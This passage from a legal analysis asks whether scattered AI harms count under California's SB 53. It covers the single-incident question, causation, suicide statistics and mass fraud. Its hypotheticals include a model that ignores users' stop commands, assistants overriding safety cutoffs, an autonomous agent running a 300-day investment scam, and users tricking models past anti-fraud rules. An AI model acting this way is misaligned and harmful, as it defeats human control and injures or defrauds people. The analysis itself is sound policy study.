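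In its summary of the case, the law firm Simpson Thacher calls the individual exposures "incidents" and says the dispute is over whether they make up one larger event. A New York judge used to that vocabulary might find it odd to call thousands of exposures, or 200 deaths in 200 homes, "a single incident".

According to JD Supra, a New York appeal court said after the GE decision that whether each asbestos claim is a separate occurrence still depends on the policy's language and the facts.

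### One attack or two

The World Trade Center insurance litigation shows how much the wording can matter. The leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, had arranged about $3.5 billion of insurance per occurrence from some two dozen insurers. Two hijacked planes hit the towers 16 minutes apart on September 11, 2001. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

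Only one of the World Trade Center's insurers had issued a final policy by the morning of September 11, 2001, so judges had to work out which draft terms bound each of the others. The first appeal ruling was *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003, on OpenJurist). Three insurers had agreed to a form that grouped all losses from "one cause" or "one series of similar causes", whatever the time or area involved. The judges held that the attacks could only be one occurrence under this definition. Travelers had used a form that didn't define "occurrence", and the judges sent that dispute to a jury because reasonable people could disagree about whether the attacks were one occurrence or two.

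The juries disagreed. On May 3, 2004, one found for Swiss Re, which had relied on the broad definition, according to *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006) by Simpson Thacher, Swiss Re's law firm. That December, another jury found two occurrences under different terms. *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (Pasich, 2005) valued that finding at up to $1.1 billion more for Silverstein. An appeal court upheld both outcomes in 2006, and Claims Journal (2006) put the total at about $4.6 billion.

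SB 53 has no clause about a "series of similar causes", and its drafters deleted the closest equivalent, "scheme, or course of conduct". Courts therefore have to interpret an undefined word, "incident", as in the Travelers dispute, but without negotiations between an insurer and a broker to help explain it.

### Why insurance cases guide but do not bind

A court reading SB 53 could reasonably look at these decisions. Judges have spent decades on nearly the same problem, and the 2024 California formula is based on what an average person would call a single event, which is close to how courts determine the ordinary meaning of a statute.

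But insurance policies are contracts, so courts interpret them by asking what the parties intended, and often resolve doubts in line with what the policyholder could reasonably expect. SB 53 is a public safety law and has no policyholder. Even within insurance, the judges in the World Trade Center case would not simply apply a meaning from liability policies, which help compensate injured outsiders, to property policies, which protect the owner's own assets. Applying a meaning from either kind of policy to a safety statute is much harder to justify.

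In insurance, a broad test helps policyholders in some cases and insurers in others, which gives judges a reason to keep it moderate. Croskey remarked in a footnote to *EOTT* that Storebrand would "most certainly" have argued for a single loss if the thefts had been large enough to exceed the policy limit. Under SB 53, however, a broader meaning of "incident" always adds to what developers must assess and disclose.

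Courts in insurance disputes count incidents after the losses have happened and the evidence is available, but a developer has to judge before releasing a model whether the injuries it might contribute to would come from one incident or many.

### A faulty update that injures 80 people

Suppose an AI assistant operates household machines for 100 million users. On March 1, its developer releases a faulty update that occasionally makes the model ignore a user's command to stop. Over the next three months, 80 people in different towns suffer serious injuries. Assume that ignoring the command counts as evading the user's control and that the case satisfies every other part of the definition. The remaining question is whether this was one incident with 80 victims or 80 incidents with one victim each.

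Now change the common cause. In a second version there is no faulty update, and the model has had the same weakness since its launch because of its general design. In a third, the design is sound, but 80 users who don't know one another each ask the assistant to override a machine's safety cutoff, and it complies. (The third version would have trouble with the list of conduct as well, but leave that aside.)

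| Test | Faulty update | General design | Similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad cause test, as in *EOTT* | 1 incident | Probably 1 | 80, unless the users had a common plan |
| Narrower cause test, as in *Apex* | Could be 1 or 80 | Probably 80 | 80 |
| New York's unfortunate-event test | Probably 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Effects test | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The faulty update is the most plausible single incident of the three. It has a date and one source, and the same fault produced every injury. The landslide decision suggests that injuries spread over three months can still be treated as having one cause. Software engineers also commonly log a bad release as one incident even when it breaks a service for many customers, and developers must apply this law.

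On the other side, the victims were in different towns and most were hurt on different days. Each injury also needed a particular machine and a person standing in the wrong place, and a New York court might treat those as intervening factors. The *Apex* formula doesn't settle the matter. Strictly, it requires the cause to be closely linked in time and space, and the update went out from one company on one day. But the losses in the *Apex* burglary were also close together, so the judges didn't have to decide how to treat scattered losses from a brief cause.

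Small changes to the facts could decide the case. If all 80 people were hurt on the night of March 1, most people would call it one incident, even if the victims were hundreds of miles apart. If instead the developer fixed the fault after 45 injuries, and a later update with a different fault injured the other 35, that would look like two incidents, neither with more than 50 victims. Similarly, when two parts of one building's roof collapsed under snow several days apart, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to find two occurrences.

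But a developer couldn't easily split the total into separate incidents by doing nothing. If it learned of the fault after 20 injuries and left the update in place, the same cause would still be operating when the other 60 people were hurt.

The weakness in the general design is a standing condition, not something set off by an event on a particular day. A developer filling in California's form would have no obvious date to enter except the product's launch. The cases about plaster and paneling still favor counting one incident, but the GE ruling strongly supports counting several, because the court looked at each exposure even though GE's failure to warn was common to all the workers.

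Similar requests are the weakest basis for treating many harms as a single incident. The jewelry thief was one person using the same method in the same store, yet the thefts counted as separate for insurance purposes. Eighty strangers who make similar requests have even less in common. The fuel thefts suggest an exception if the users were working together, which matters more for organized fraud than for accidents.

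### How a product could become one incident

A broad cause test is a problem because nearly all of a product's harms have some cause in common. Fifty-one injuries among 100 million users is about one per two million users. If all injuries resulting from the model's design counted together, with no time limit, a product that seriously injured one user a month would pass the threshold in a little over four years. The "incident" would last from the product's launch until the company withdrew it. A lawyer could go further and trace the injuries to a training method that the company used for several models, which would make harms across its whole product line one incident.

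The single-incident requirement would then exclude very little. A popular product could meet the casualty threshold by staying on the market long enough, provided the injuries involved listed conduct.

The structure of SB 53's definition also counts against treating a model's release as the incident. The definition lists the developer's deployment of a model and the incident as separate elements. If they were the same, the legislature would have described the same thing twice.

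This argument also creates some difficulty for treating the faulty update as a single incident, because sending out an update is a form of deployment. A better argument is that the malfunction was the incident and the update triggered it. GE's turbines were separate machines at thousands of sites, whereas a model that runs on its developer's servers can fail for everyone at once because everyone uses the same weights. The developer would answer that each user's session runs separately, and that in almost all of them the model stopped when told to. A judge who took seriously the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally might still treat the malfunction as one incident, at least if the fault had a clear start and the developer could have ended it with one fix.

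For the 200 deaths in 200 homes, the most useful evidence would therefore be a record of when the model changed. If investigators found that 60 of the deaths followed a particular update and resulted from the same fault, those 60 might count as one incident, which would exceed the casualty threshold. The other 140 would probably still be separate incidents if they had only the product in common.

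## How closely must the model be tied to the harm?

Even if a court treats the 60 deaths that followed one update as a single incident, the developer could still argue that those people would have died anyway, or that illness, debt or a family crisis led to their deaths rather than the model. The answer depends on what "materially contribute" means, which SB 53 doesn't define. The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's copy of the act doesn't mention fault, so a developer can have a catastrophic risk to assess even if it took every reasonable precaution.

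### What counts as a material contribution

The simplest legal test of cause is the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when two causes would each have been enough on their own. If two people separately poison the same drink, and either dose would have killed the victim, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway.

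California courts use a broader test, based on whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction for civil cases, defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The test usually gives the same answer as the but-for test, because conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The exception is for independent causes that were each sufficient to produce the harm, as with the two poisoners.

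"Substantial" is a low bar. According to a ruling quoted in the instruction's commentary, even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is enough, although an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" one is not. In the California Supreme Court case *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), a jury assigned an asbestos maker only 1.2 percent of the fault for a shipyard worker's fatal lung cancer, and the family still won a judgment of about $179,000 against it. The court warned that defendants had misused "substantial" to argue that a real but-for cause was too small to count. A developer might likewise use "materially" to argue that its model's contribution was too small.

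SB 53 names neither test, but a court would probably read "materially contribute" as something close to the substantial-factor test. It might even read the phrase more loosely, because the legislature used stronger words for the reporting triggers that need only one death. Those triggers require a theft of model weights that "results in" death or injury, or a loss of control "causing" it. Different words in the same section usually have different meanings. A model that was one of several influences on a suicide might therefore materially contribute to it, even if nobody could show that the person would otherwise have lived.

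Earlier bills used the phrase "caused or materially enabled." California's SB 1047 applied it to harms from a model, and New York's June 2025 text applied it to harms from a developer's handling of one. Enabling something usually means making it possible or much easier. That describes providing instructions for a nerve agent well, but it poorly describes a chatbot deepening the despair of someone who already has the means to die. "Contribute," the word in the current laws, fits the chatbot case better. On this one element, the current laws are therefore probably a little more open to scattered harm than the earlier bills were.

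### When a person acts in between

Many scattered harms pass through a human decision. A swindler uses the model's script, or a user acts on its advice. New York lawmakers wrote a rule for this into the June 2025 text, which AGORA preserves. Harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" counted only if three conditions were met:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
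- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The second condition would have been hard to apply to scattered harm. If one user in a million uses a model to commit a crime, a developer with 100 million users can expect about a hundred criminals, yet crime is not a probable consequence of giving any particular user access. A court would have had to decide whether to assess probability across all users or for each one. It would also have had to decide whether a person who dies by suicide is an intervening actor, or whether the phrase covers only people who hurt others.

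The New York State Senate's 2026 replacement text has no such rule. As with the single-incident requirement, the change is weak evidence of what legislators thought about scattered harm. But the new definition clearly allows for a human act between the model and the harm. A nerve agent designed with a model's help kills nobody until a person releases it, so the weapons clause would be nearly useless if a human decision always broke the causal link.

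New York kept a clause that lets a large developer assert that another person, entity or factor "may be responsible" for the harm. The clause helps developers less than it seems to, because two people can both contribute to one death. In California tort law, a defendant can't escape responsibility just because someone else was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

### Information and software from elsewhere

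Two of the exclusions in these laws also limit causation. The exclusion for publicly accessible information is based on the idea that a model makes little difference when it repeats what is already on a public website.

This exclusion covers less scattered harm than it first appears to. It would cover a chatbot that repeats a published fact about a drug overdose, but it would be much harder to apply to one that spends months encouraging a particular user to die, because the danger comes from the encouragement and no website offers a similar conversation. A model that runs a fraud by itself also does more than supply information.

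SB 1047 had a different version of this exclusion, for information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". SB 53 dropped the reference to an ordinary person, so a developer may now be able to point to an obscure technical paper that few people could find. SB 53 is stricter about the source of the information. SB 1047 would have accepted any source other than a model covered by the bill, including smaller AI models. SB 53 does not accept any foundation model as a source, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

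The other exclusion concerns a frontier model combined with other software. This matters because many people use frontier models through apps built by other companies, and SB 53 counts making a model available for such combinations as deployment. If a companion app relies on the model to write its messages, the exclusion probably wouldn't protect the model's developer. It would apply if the model only translated the app's menus and a separate program wrote the messages. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarizes the equivalent federal exclusion without mentioning software, referring only to harm "to which the model did not materially contribute."

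### Forecasts and reports

Causation matters under these laws at two different times. A catastrophic risk concerns harm that hasn't happened yet, so a credible forecast that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths could satisfy the causal element even though nobody can predict who will die. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, fits this approach because it directs verifiers to consider the "probability and magnitude" of a model's benefits and risks.

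*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes forecasts of this kind for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the expected number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion).

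Under the paper's central assumptions, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year if the model is public. This figure is very uncertain because many of the inputs are the authors' own illustrative choices. The paper also cautions that the figure is an annual total over many attacks, whereas the $1 billion in SB 53 must come from a single incident. A forecast can therefore show that a model would cause a large enough loss without showing that it poses a catastrophic risk under the law.

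Unless another trigger applies, a developer has to report only harm that has already happened, "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which requires some evidence that the predicted harm occurred. In New York and Illinois, a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred can be enough to start the reporting deadline, and statistics might support that belief even if they couldn't identify any of the victims.

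### An illustration with 100 million users

The following example uses an invented 1 percent effect, not a finding about any real chatbot. It covers only causation, leaving aside the list of conduct and the single-incident requirement.

Suppose 100 million people use a model, and without it 14 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year, close to the US rate. That is 14,000 deaths a year. If the model raises the rate by 1 percent, 140 more people die each year, nearly three times the casualty threshold.

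"Materially" describes the model's contribution to the deaths that count toward the threshold, not those deaths' share of all suicides. If 140 people would have lived without the model, its contribution to their deaths was hardly trivial, though a developer might object that a 1 percent change is too small to be material.

The extra deaths would still be hard to see in the annual total. When rare events happen independently, their number varies from year to year by about the square root of the average. The square root of 14,000 is about 118, so 140 extra deaths are only 1.2 times the typical random variation. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in about one year in eight. Researchers often want an effect to be about twice the random variation before they take it seriously, and with 140 extra deaths a year, the total would reach that level in only about one year in five.

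This problem grows with the number of users. The table assumes the same baseline rate and shows what it would take to add 51 deaths, the smallest number above the threshold.

| Users | Suicides expected in a year without the model | Typical random variation | Increase that adds 51 deaths | 51 deaths as a multiple of random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 140 | 12 | 36% | 4.3 |
| 10 million | 1,400 | 37 | 3.6% | 1.4 |
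| 100 million | 14,000 | 118 | 0.36% | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 140,000 | 374 | 0.036% | 0.14 |

Because the threshold is a fixed number of people, the most popular products can reach it with effects that are nearly impossible to detect by counting deaths. A model with a billion users could add 51 deaths through a tiny effect, and the total would barely change. A model with only a million users would have to be very dangerous to add that many, and the increase would be obvious to anyone who counted.

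A forecast doesn't have this problem. If the developer had good reason to believe in the 1 percent effect, it could be almost certain that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths, because random variation in a group of 140 is only about 12. The uncertainty would be about the effect itself. If the model had a one-in-ten chance of having this effect and otherwise had none, the chance of exceeding the threshold would also be one in ten, and the statute doesn't specify whether that is a material risk.

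The model might also prevent suicides. If it contributed to 140 deaths and prevented 200, the total would fall by 60, and a study of the total would make the model look safe. The state definitions depend on whether the model will contribute to deaths and have no provision for subtracting the lives it saves. A forecast based on net changes, like the one for cyberattacks, could therefore miss a risk that the definitions cover.

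### Whether it can kill and whether it did

Courts have dealt with similar problems in toxic exposure cases, where they separate general causation (whether an exposure can cause this kind of illness at all) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's illness). A large study can establish general causation without establishing specific causation.

Some courts use a rule of thumb called doubling of the risk to infer from group statistics whether an exposure caused one person's illness. Plaintiffs in civil cases must show that causation is more likely than not, and under rulings collected by the Judicial Council of California, a plaintiff loses if the probabilities are evenly balanced. If an exposure multiplies the risk of an illness by r, then (r − 1)/r of the cases among exposed people are due to the exposure. That share exceeds half only if r is greater than 2. In the suicide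 example r is 1.01, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one user's death is about 1 percent. All 14,140 families could sue and lose on this evidence, although 140 of the deaths would not have happened without the model.

The rule is crude because it treats every user as average. Suppose all 140 extra deaths were among 100,000 users who had long conversations about suicide, and that 100 of those users would have died that year anyway. Deaths in this group would rise from 100 to 240, so r would be 2.4, and the chance that the model made the difference in one of these deaths would be 58 percent. Evidence about an individual can also change the odds. A transcript may show what a chatbot told someone an hour before their death, which is better evidence than most toxic exposures leave.

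*Rutherford* relaxed the proof of causation required in asbestos cases. Charles Rutherford worked at a naval shipyard for 40 years, breathed dust from several makers' products, and smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for at least 30 years. No doctor could say which maker's fibers had started the cancer. The court held that his family had to show only that exposure to the company's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor contributing to his *risk* of cancer.

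A rule about contributing to risk fits statistical harm less well than it seems to. A first jury had already found that asbestos caused Rutherford's cancer, and the remaining question was how to hold one of many makers responsible. A family in the suicide example usually knows which chatbot their relative used but can't show that it caused the suicide.

Market-share liability has the same limitation. It comes from the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), about DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Two women alleged that their mothers' use of DES had given them cancer, but they couldn't identify which of about 200 manufacturers had made the drug their mothers took. The court voted four to three to let them proceed. Under its rule, each manufacturer pays in proportion to its market share, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sindell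 v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*. Justice Richardson dissented because the plaintiffs could recover "without any proof that any defendant caused or even probably caused" their injuries.

A court could adapt the idea to unidentifiable victims by making the developer pay about 1 percent of the damages for each of the 14,140 deaths. The total would be right, but most of the money would go to families whose relatives would have died anyway. This would go well beyond *Sindell*, in which the plaintiffs at least blamed their injuries on a particular drug. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem either, since plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, though not fault.

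All of these rules decide who pays damages, and they don't bind a court deciding what a developer must disclose. A regulator could reasonably argue that a strong study showing at least 51 extra deaths is enough to make them reportable, because the statute requires only that the harm occurred and doesn't require a list of victims. The developer would reply that it shouldn't be penalized for failing to report deaths nobody can identify. The regulator seems to have the better argument when the evidence is strong, but the annual total in the suicide example is far too weak.

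### Who could find out

Several years of totals would help somewhat. Over four years, there would be 560 extra deaths in the example, against random variation of about 237. But national suicide rates often change by more than 1 percent from year to year for other reasons, so researchers could not know the baseline precisely enough to detect the extra deaths. Comparing users with non-users would mislead if lonely people use chatbots more, since they may already be at higher risk.

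Even a perfect experiment could fail to detect the harm. Suppose the developer randomly gave half of its 100 million users a version without the harmful effect for a year. It would expect 7,000 deaths in that half and 7,070 in the other. That difference of 70 is smaller than the difference chance alone could easily produce, which has a standard deviation of about 119.

Researchers would do better to study the users most at risk. In the group of 100,000, the extra 140 deaths would be 14 times the random variation, so a study of that group would almost certainly detect them. To identify the group, researchers would need records of who discussed suicide with the model, what it replied and which version they were using. They could then check whether deaths rose after a particular update, which would also help show whether the deaths came from a single incident.

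No single organization is likely to hold all of this information. The developer may have transcripts, version histories and automated warnings about self-harm. If people use the model through another company's app, that company may have the account names and full conversations, while the developer sees only requests from the app. State records offices hold death certificates, which give the cause of death but don't normally mention chatbots. Families may have the dead person's phone. Linking these records would require names and strong privacy protections.

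Anterola and colleagues describe a similar gap for cyberattacks. Auditors would need data on how often users get past a developer's monitoring, how often its identity checks approve the wrong people, and how well its safeguards resist attempts to defeat them.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to link their logs to death records. A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but the developer chooses the method. This gives developers an incentive not to investigate deaths among their users, because they may discover something they have to report within 15 days.

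## Could mass fraud meet the threshold?

Causation is usually easier to prove for fraud than for deaths among a chatbot's users. Banks record who paid, how much and when, and most victims would have kept their money if nobody had lied to them. Fraud also fits the rest of the definition better than other scattered harms do, because SB 53's list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense" and stolen money is a loss of property.

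Suppose one AI agent, a frontier model that can plan and act online, runs an investment scam by itself for 300 days and takes $500 from each of three million people. Suppose instead that 3,000 criminals who don't know one another use the same model to help with their own scams, and each takes $500 apiece from 1,000 people. The victims lose $1.5 billion either way, but the legal results differ.

| Element | One agent's campaign | 3,000 unconnected criminals |
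|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion lost | Yes | Only if all the scams count together |
| Theft by false pretense | Yes | Yes, but people are committing it with the model's help |
| No meaningful human oversight | Probably met, if nobody directs the agent once it starts | Not met |
| Material contribution | Yes | Depends on how much each criminal relied on the model |
| Single incident | Doubtful | Almost certainly not |

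### Lies, money and intent

In California, theft by false pretense means getting owners to hand over their property by knowingly deceiving them. An agent that invents an investment and collects money for it fits that description. Some victims might intend only to lend the money, which lawyers would call theft by trick, but the distinction matters little because the statute covers theft in general.

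Intent is harder to establish, because people disagree about whether a model can intend anything. SB 53 avoids much of this problem because its test is whether the conduct would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A judge would presumably infer intent from behavior, as judges do with human defendants. An agent that shows people fake profits and makes excuses when they try to withdraw their money is behaving like a thief, unlike a customer service model that misquotes a price by mistake.

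The July 2025 version of the bill counted damage to "rights in money or property", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law doesn't mention money, but it covers intangible property, which includes bank balances and cryptocurrency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes lost equity value from its definition of property. That exclusion shouldn't affect the agent's victims, who lose the cash they paid even if they thought they were buying shares. It could matter if a model spread false rumors that pushed up a real company's share price before the price collapsed, since investors' losses would then be lost equity value.

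If a bank reimburses a customer, the bank has lost the money instead, so the total loss stays the same. But if the police freeze $600 million of the $1.5 billion and return it, a developer could argue that the victims lost only $900 million. The statute doesn't address whether recovered money reduces the loss.

### How much money people lose to fraud

A single operation can take more than a billion dollars. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued IM Mastery Academy, an alleged investment-training scam that took in over a billion dollars from consumers around the world. The FTC described the lawsuit in its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The testimony attributes the alleged scam to a business, not to an AI agent.

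The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.877 billion in losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. The FBI labeled 22,364 of about a million complaints as related to AI. Those complaints reported losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses, including $632 million from investment scams.

The AI figure could be too high or too low. It misses victims who never realized that a model had written to them or cloned a voice, and the FBI thinks there are many of these. But a complaint needs only to mention AI to get the label, so the figure could include a conventional scam that advertised a fictitious AI trading program. The FBI's comparison tables for older victims have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so the data can't show how fast this kind of fraud is growing.

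Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC's database for 2025, up from over $12 billion the year before. Adding that figure to the FBI's would count some losses twice, because the FBI center contributes reports to the same database. Both figures leave out people who never complain. The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. After adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated that fraud cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

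The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, similarly adjusted the FBI's data for 2025. It estimated total losses at $148 billion and losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, both about seven times the FBI's figures. If the group simply multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor, its AI-fraud estimate has the same labeling problem.

The FBI's total for AI-related losses would pass a billion dollars if it grew by 12 percent, but that wouldn't mean a catastrophic risk had materialized. The total combines losses from thousands of complaints, and the published figures don't distinguish frontier models from smaller ones. They also don't show how many complaints involved the same operation, or whether a person was supervising the AI.

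### A criminal can be the human supervisor

Theft counts under SB 53 only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The natural reading is that any one of the three, if meaningful, excludes the conduct. The statute doesn't require the human to work for the developer or have good intentions, so a criminal who directs the model closely is providing oversight.

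The 3,000 unconnected criminals fail the test because they choose the victims, edit the model's messages and decide where the money goes. Adding together the losses they cause wouldn't change that, because none of the thefts is on the list.

SB 53's clause on crimes covers theft that a model carries out itself, so a fraud that a criminal closely supervises falls outside the definition, even though the victims lose just as much. Ordinary criminal law already covers people who use a tool to steal.

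I don't think the clause on evading control covers this fraud. A lawyer might try it instead because it has no oversight condition, and many of the criminals probably had to trick the model into ignoring its developer's rules against fraud. But the statute requires the model to evade control, and here the users evaded the developer's control while the model did what they asked.

The July text was looser because it covered theft with "limited human intervention". If someone approved a scam's general plan and checked on it once a week, their intervention might be limited but still meaningful. Some supervised scams could therefore have met the July version of the element but would not meet the enacted one. The U.S. House of Representatives bill drops "supervision" and keeps "oversight or intervention", which probably changes little because oversight and supervision mean nearly the same thing.

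The agent's campaign fits the clause better, but somebody presumably started it. If the operator typed one instruction and never checked on the agent again, the developer could argue that the instruction itself was human oversight. Because a person starts nearly every model, that reading would limit the clause mostly to models that had escaped control, which the statute lists separately.

An operator who checks the agent's takings every evening is a closer case. The campaign takes money from 10,000 people a day, and one person couldn't review every theft, since even a minute on each would take 167 hours. But a call center manager supervises the center without listening to every call. I would look at whether the operator's checks ever changed what the agent did, for example by leading the operator to drop unprofitable scripts and move the agent to new targets. Only watching the balance rise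 would not be supervision in any useful sense.

The developer's own staff might also count as human oversight, for example if they had reviewed some of the agent's conversations after an automated warning and left the account open. To use that review as a defense, the developer would have to argue that the oversight was meaningful even though its staff let a billion-dollar fraud continue.

Most cases on record involve a lot of human direction. The FBI describes AI as a tool that criminals use to write convincing emails, create fake profiles and imitate voices. In investment scams, it lets them generate thousands of conversations that look different to each potential victim. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Organized criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams and force trafficked people to do the work. If those groups replaced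 their workers with AI agents, whether the oversight element was met would depend on how closely the bosses managed the agents.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a more autonomous operation in which a criminal used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. The agent made some decisions, including which data to take, but a person directed the operation. Extortion is on SB 53's list, but that much human direction would probably keep the case outside the definition.

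### When many thefts are one theft

Criminal courts have had to decide when to count a series of small thefts as one large theft, because the total can determine whether the crime is a felony. Their rules don't define "incident", but they address nearly the same problem. For a statute that lists theft by name, they are a closer comparison than insurance law.

The leading California case is *People v. Bailey* (1961), which the Supreme Court of California describes in detail in *People v. Whitmer* (2014). Bailey falsely told a welfare office that a man she had been living with had moved out, and she kept receiving payments she wasn't entitled to. Each payment was below $200, then the threshold for grand theft, but together they exceeded it. The court upheld her conviction for one count of grand theft, holding that takings count together when they come from "one intention, one general impulse,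 and one plan."

Jeffrey Whitmer managed a motorcycle dealership and arranged 20 sales to fictitious buyers on 13 dates. The dealership lost more than $250,000. A jury convicted him of 20 grand thefts, and he argued that there was only one because all the sales were part of a single scheme. The court said the sales were separate thefts "even if committed pursuant to a single overarching scheme," because Whitmer had prepared new false paperwork for each one, whereas Bailey had told one lie and then collected a series of payments. The court still overturned 19 of the convictions, because appeal courts had applied the more lenient rule for decades and the judges thought it would be unfair to change it retroactively.

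Justice Liu agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its reach. In Liu's view, the "scheme" in Whitmer's case was just a repeated method, which doesn't turn many thefts into one. Takings that come from one intention, impulse and plan would still be one theft under *Bailey*, even if they happened on separate occasions. Liu also pointed out that Bailey's conduct could be described as many acts, since Bailey accepted each payment separately. Justice Rushing, dissenting, thought the majority had put the future of the *Bailey* rule in doubt.

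The legislature has since written the rule into the Penal Code. AB 2356, which became law in June 2022, added a subdivision to section 487, the grand theft statute. According to a later California Senate analysis, the subdivision lets prosecutors add up the value taken in "distinct but related acts" if the acts share one intention, impulse and plan. That wording makes it harder to argue that separate acts can never count together. In *People v. Graves*, a California Court of Appeal case, a grand theft conviction rested on 51 petty thefts from Target, each worth less than the current $950 threshold for grand theft.

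A newer provision, section 490.3, seems to go further. The *Revised ORT Cheat Sheet* (2024) from the Sacramento County District Attorney's Office summarizes it for prosecutors. The summary describes adding up the value of one or more thefts in a single charge and doesn't mention a common plan.

Bailey, Whitmer and Graves each stole from one victim, whereas the agent steals from three million. That may not be a problem, because appeal courts had already allowed prosecutors to add up thefts from more than one victim when they resulted from one scheme, according to the official digest of AB 2356, reproduced in Plural Policy's *Theft* (2022).

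### Is the agent's campaign a single incident?

How the agent deceived people would matter a lot. If it set up one fake investment website and three million people paid through it, the campaign would resemble Bailey's one lie followed by many payments. If it wrote a different false story for each person, the campaign would look more like Whitmer's 20 sets of paperwork and would most naturally count as three million thefts.

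But a personalized story doesn't rule out a common plan. If the agent kept one list of targets, moved the money through the same accounts and shifted its effort toward whatever was working, that would be good evidence of one plan, even if thousands of copies of the model were talking to victims at once. If each copy had started with the same instructions but worked alone, they would share something closer to what Liu called a method. A 2024 proposal, AB 1794, would have treated a single method as relevant evidence of one plan, along with thefts close together in time or place, according to the bill text on CalMatters.

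Even if 300 days of thefts were clearly part of one plan, that would show only that prosecutors could charge them as one theft. The thefts wouldn't necessarily be one incident under SB 53. Theft law has several express rules for adding up losses, such as those for employees who steal from an employer over 12 months and for stolen credit cards used over six months. SB 53 has no such rule. Liu observed that when the legislature wants to add up separate petty thefts, "it knows how to say so", and a developer could make the same argument about SB 53.

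*Bailey* provides a partial answer to this. The court there added up the welfare payments by interpreting the word "theft", without any special statutory rule, and a court applying SB 53 could interpret "incident" the same way. It could also set aside one of the main reasons for counting separately in *Whitmer*, that a serial thief shouldn't get a "felony discount" by having many thefts treated as one. Under SB 53, splitting a fraud into separate incidents would instead benefit the developer by keeping the total below the threshold.

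Section 12022.6, a former sentencing law, is a closer match to SB 53's billion-dollar test. It added prison time when total losses passed set amounts, and it let courts combine losses from separate charges that arose from "a common scheme or plan". In Whitmer's case, the jury convicted him of 20 separate thefts and still applied the section to a combined loss of more than $200,000.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have had much the same effect, because it still covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". The agent's campaign was plainly a scheme, so the $1.5 billion would have counted together.

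The July wording probably wouldn't have covered the 3,000 unconnected criminals, because they had no scheme in common. A lawyer could have argued that the model's repeated help was one course of conduct by the model, but each criminal decided separately how to use that help. The argument would also have had to meet the "limited human intervention" requirement.

Under the enacted wording, I think a court would more likely than not refuse to treat a 300-day campaign as a single incident. People would call it a scam or a fraud, and few would call it an incident. The best argument for treating it as one is that a single agent did everything, and a judge who read the act liberally could accept that. The reporting deadline would also be awkward to apply, because at $5 million a day the losses would pass a billion dollars on the 201st day, which would differ little from the days before it, with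 another 10,000 thefts.

The result would be different if the agent worked faster. Suppose it sent a false security warning through a popular banking app on a Saturday morning, and by Sunday night three million people had each moved $500 into accounts it controlled. Most people would call that one incident, and the criminal cases would support that view, because one lie produced all the payments.

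A developer assessing a new model therefore can't dismiss fraud just because a slow campaign might not count. It has to consider foreseeable risks, and a model that can run the 300-day scam without supervision may also be able to run the weekend one. The model would need to work 150 times as fast, but that might only require running more copies. Banks' payment limits and fraud checks could still prevent the weekend scam, so the developer would have to estimate how much money the model could move before someone stopped it.

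## Could harm to users' mental health meet the threshold?

Fraud involves a crime on SB 53's list. The harm when a chatbot feeds a user's delusions or encourages a suicide may be far worse than losing $500, but it is harder to match with anything on the list because it happens through conversation. The number of people at risk is much less of an obstacle to meeting the threshold.

### How many users are in distress

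In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress, with a separate figure for each of three groups. The last column below applies those shares to 800 million weekly users, the round figure for ChatGPT given in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
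|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
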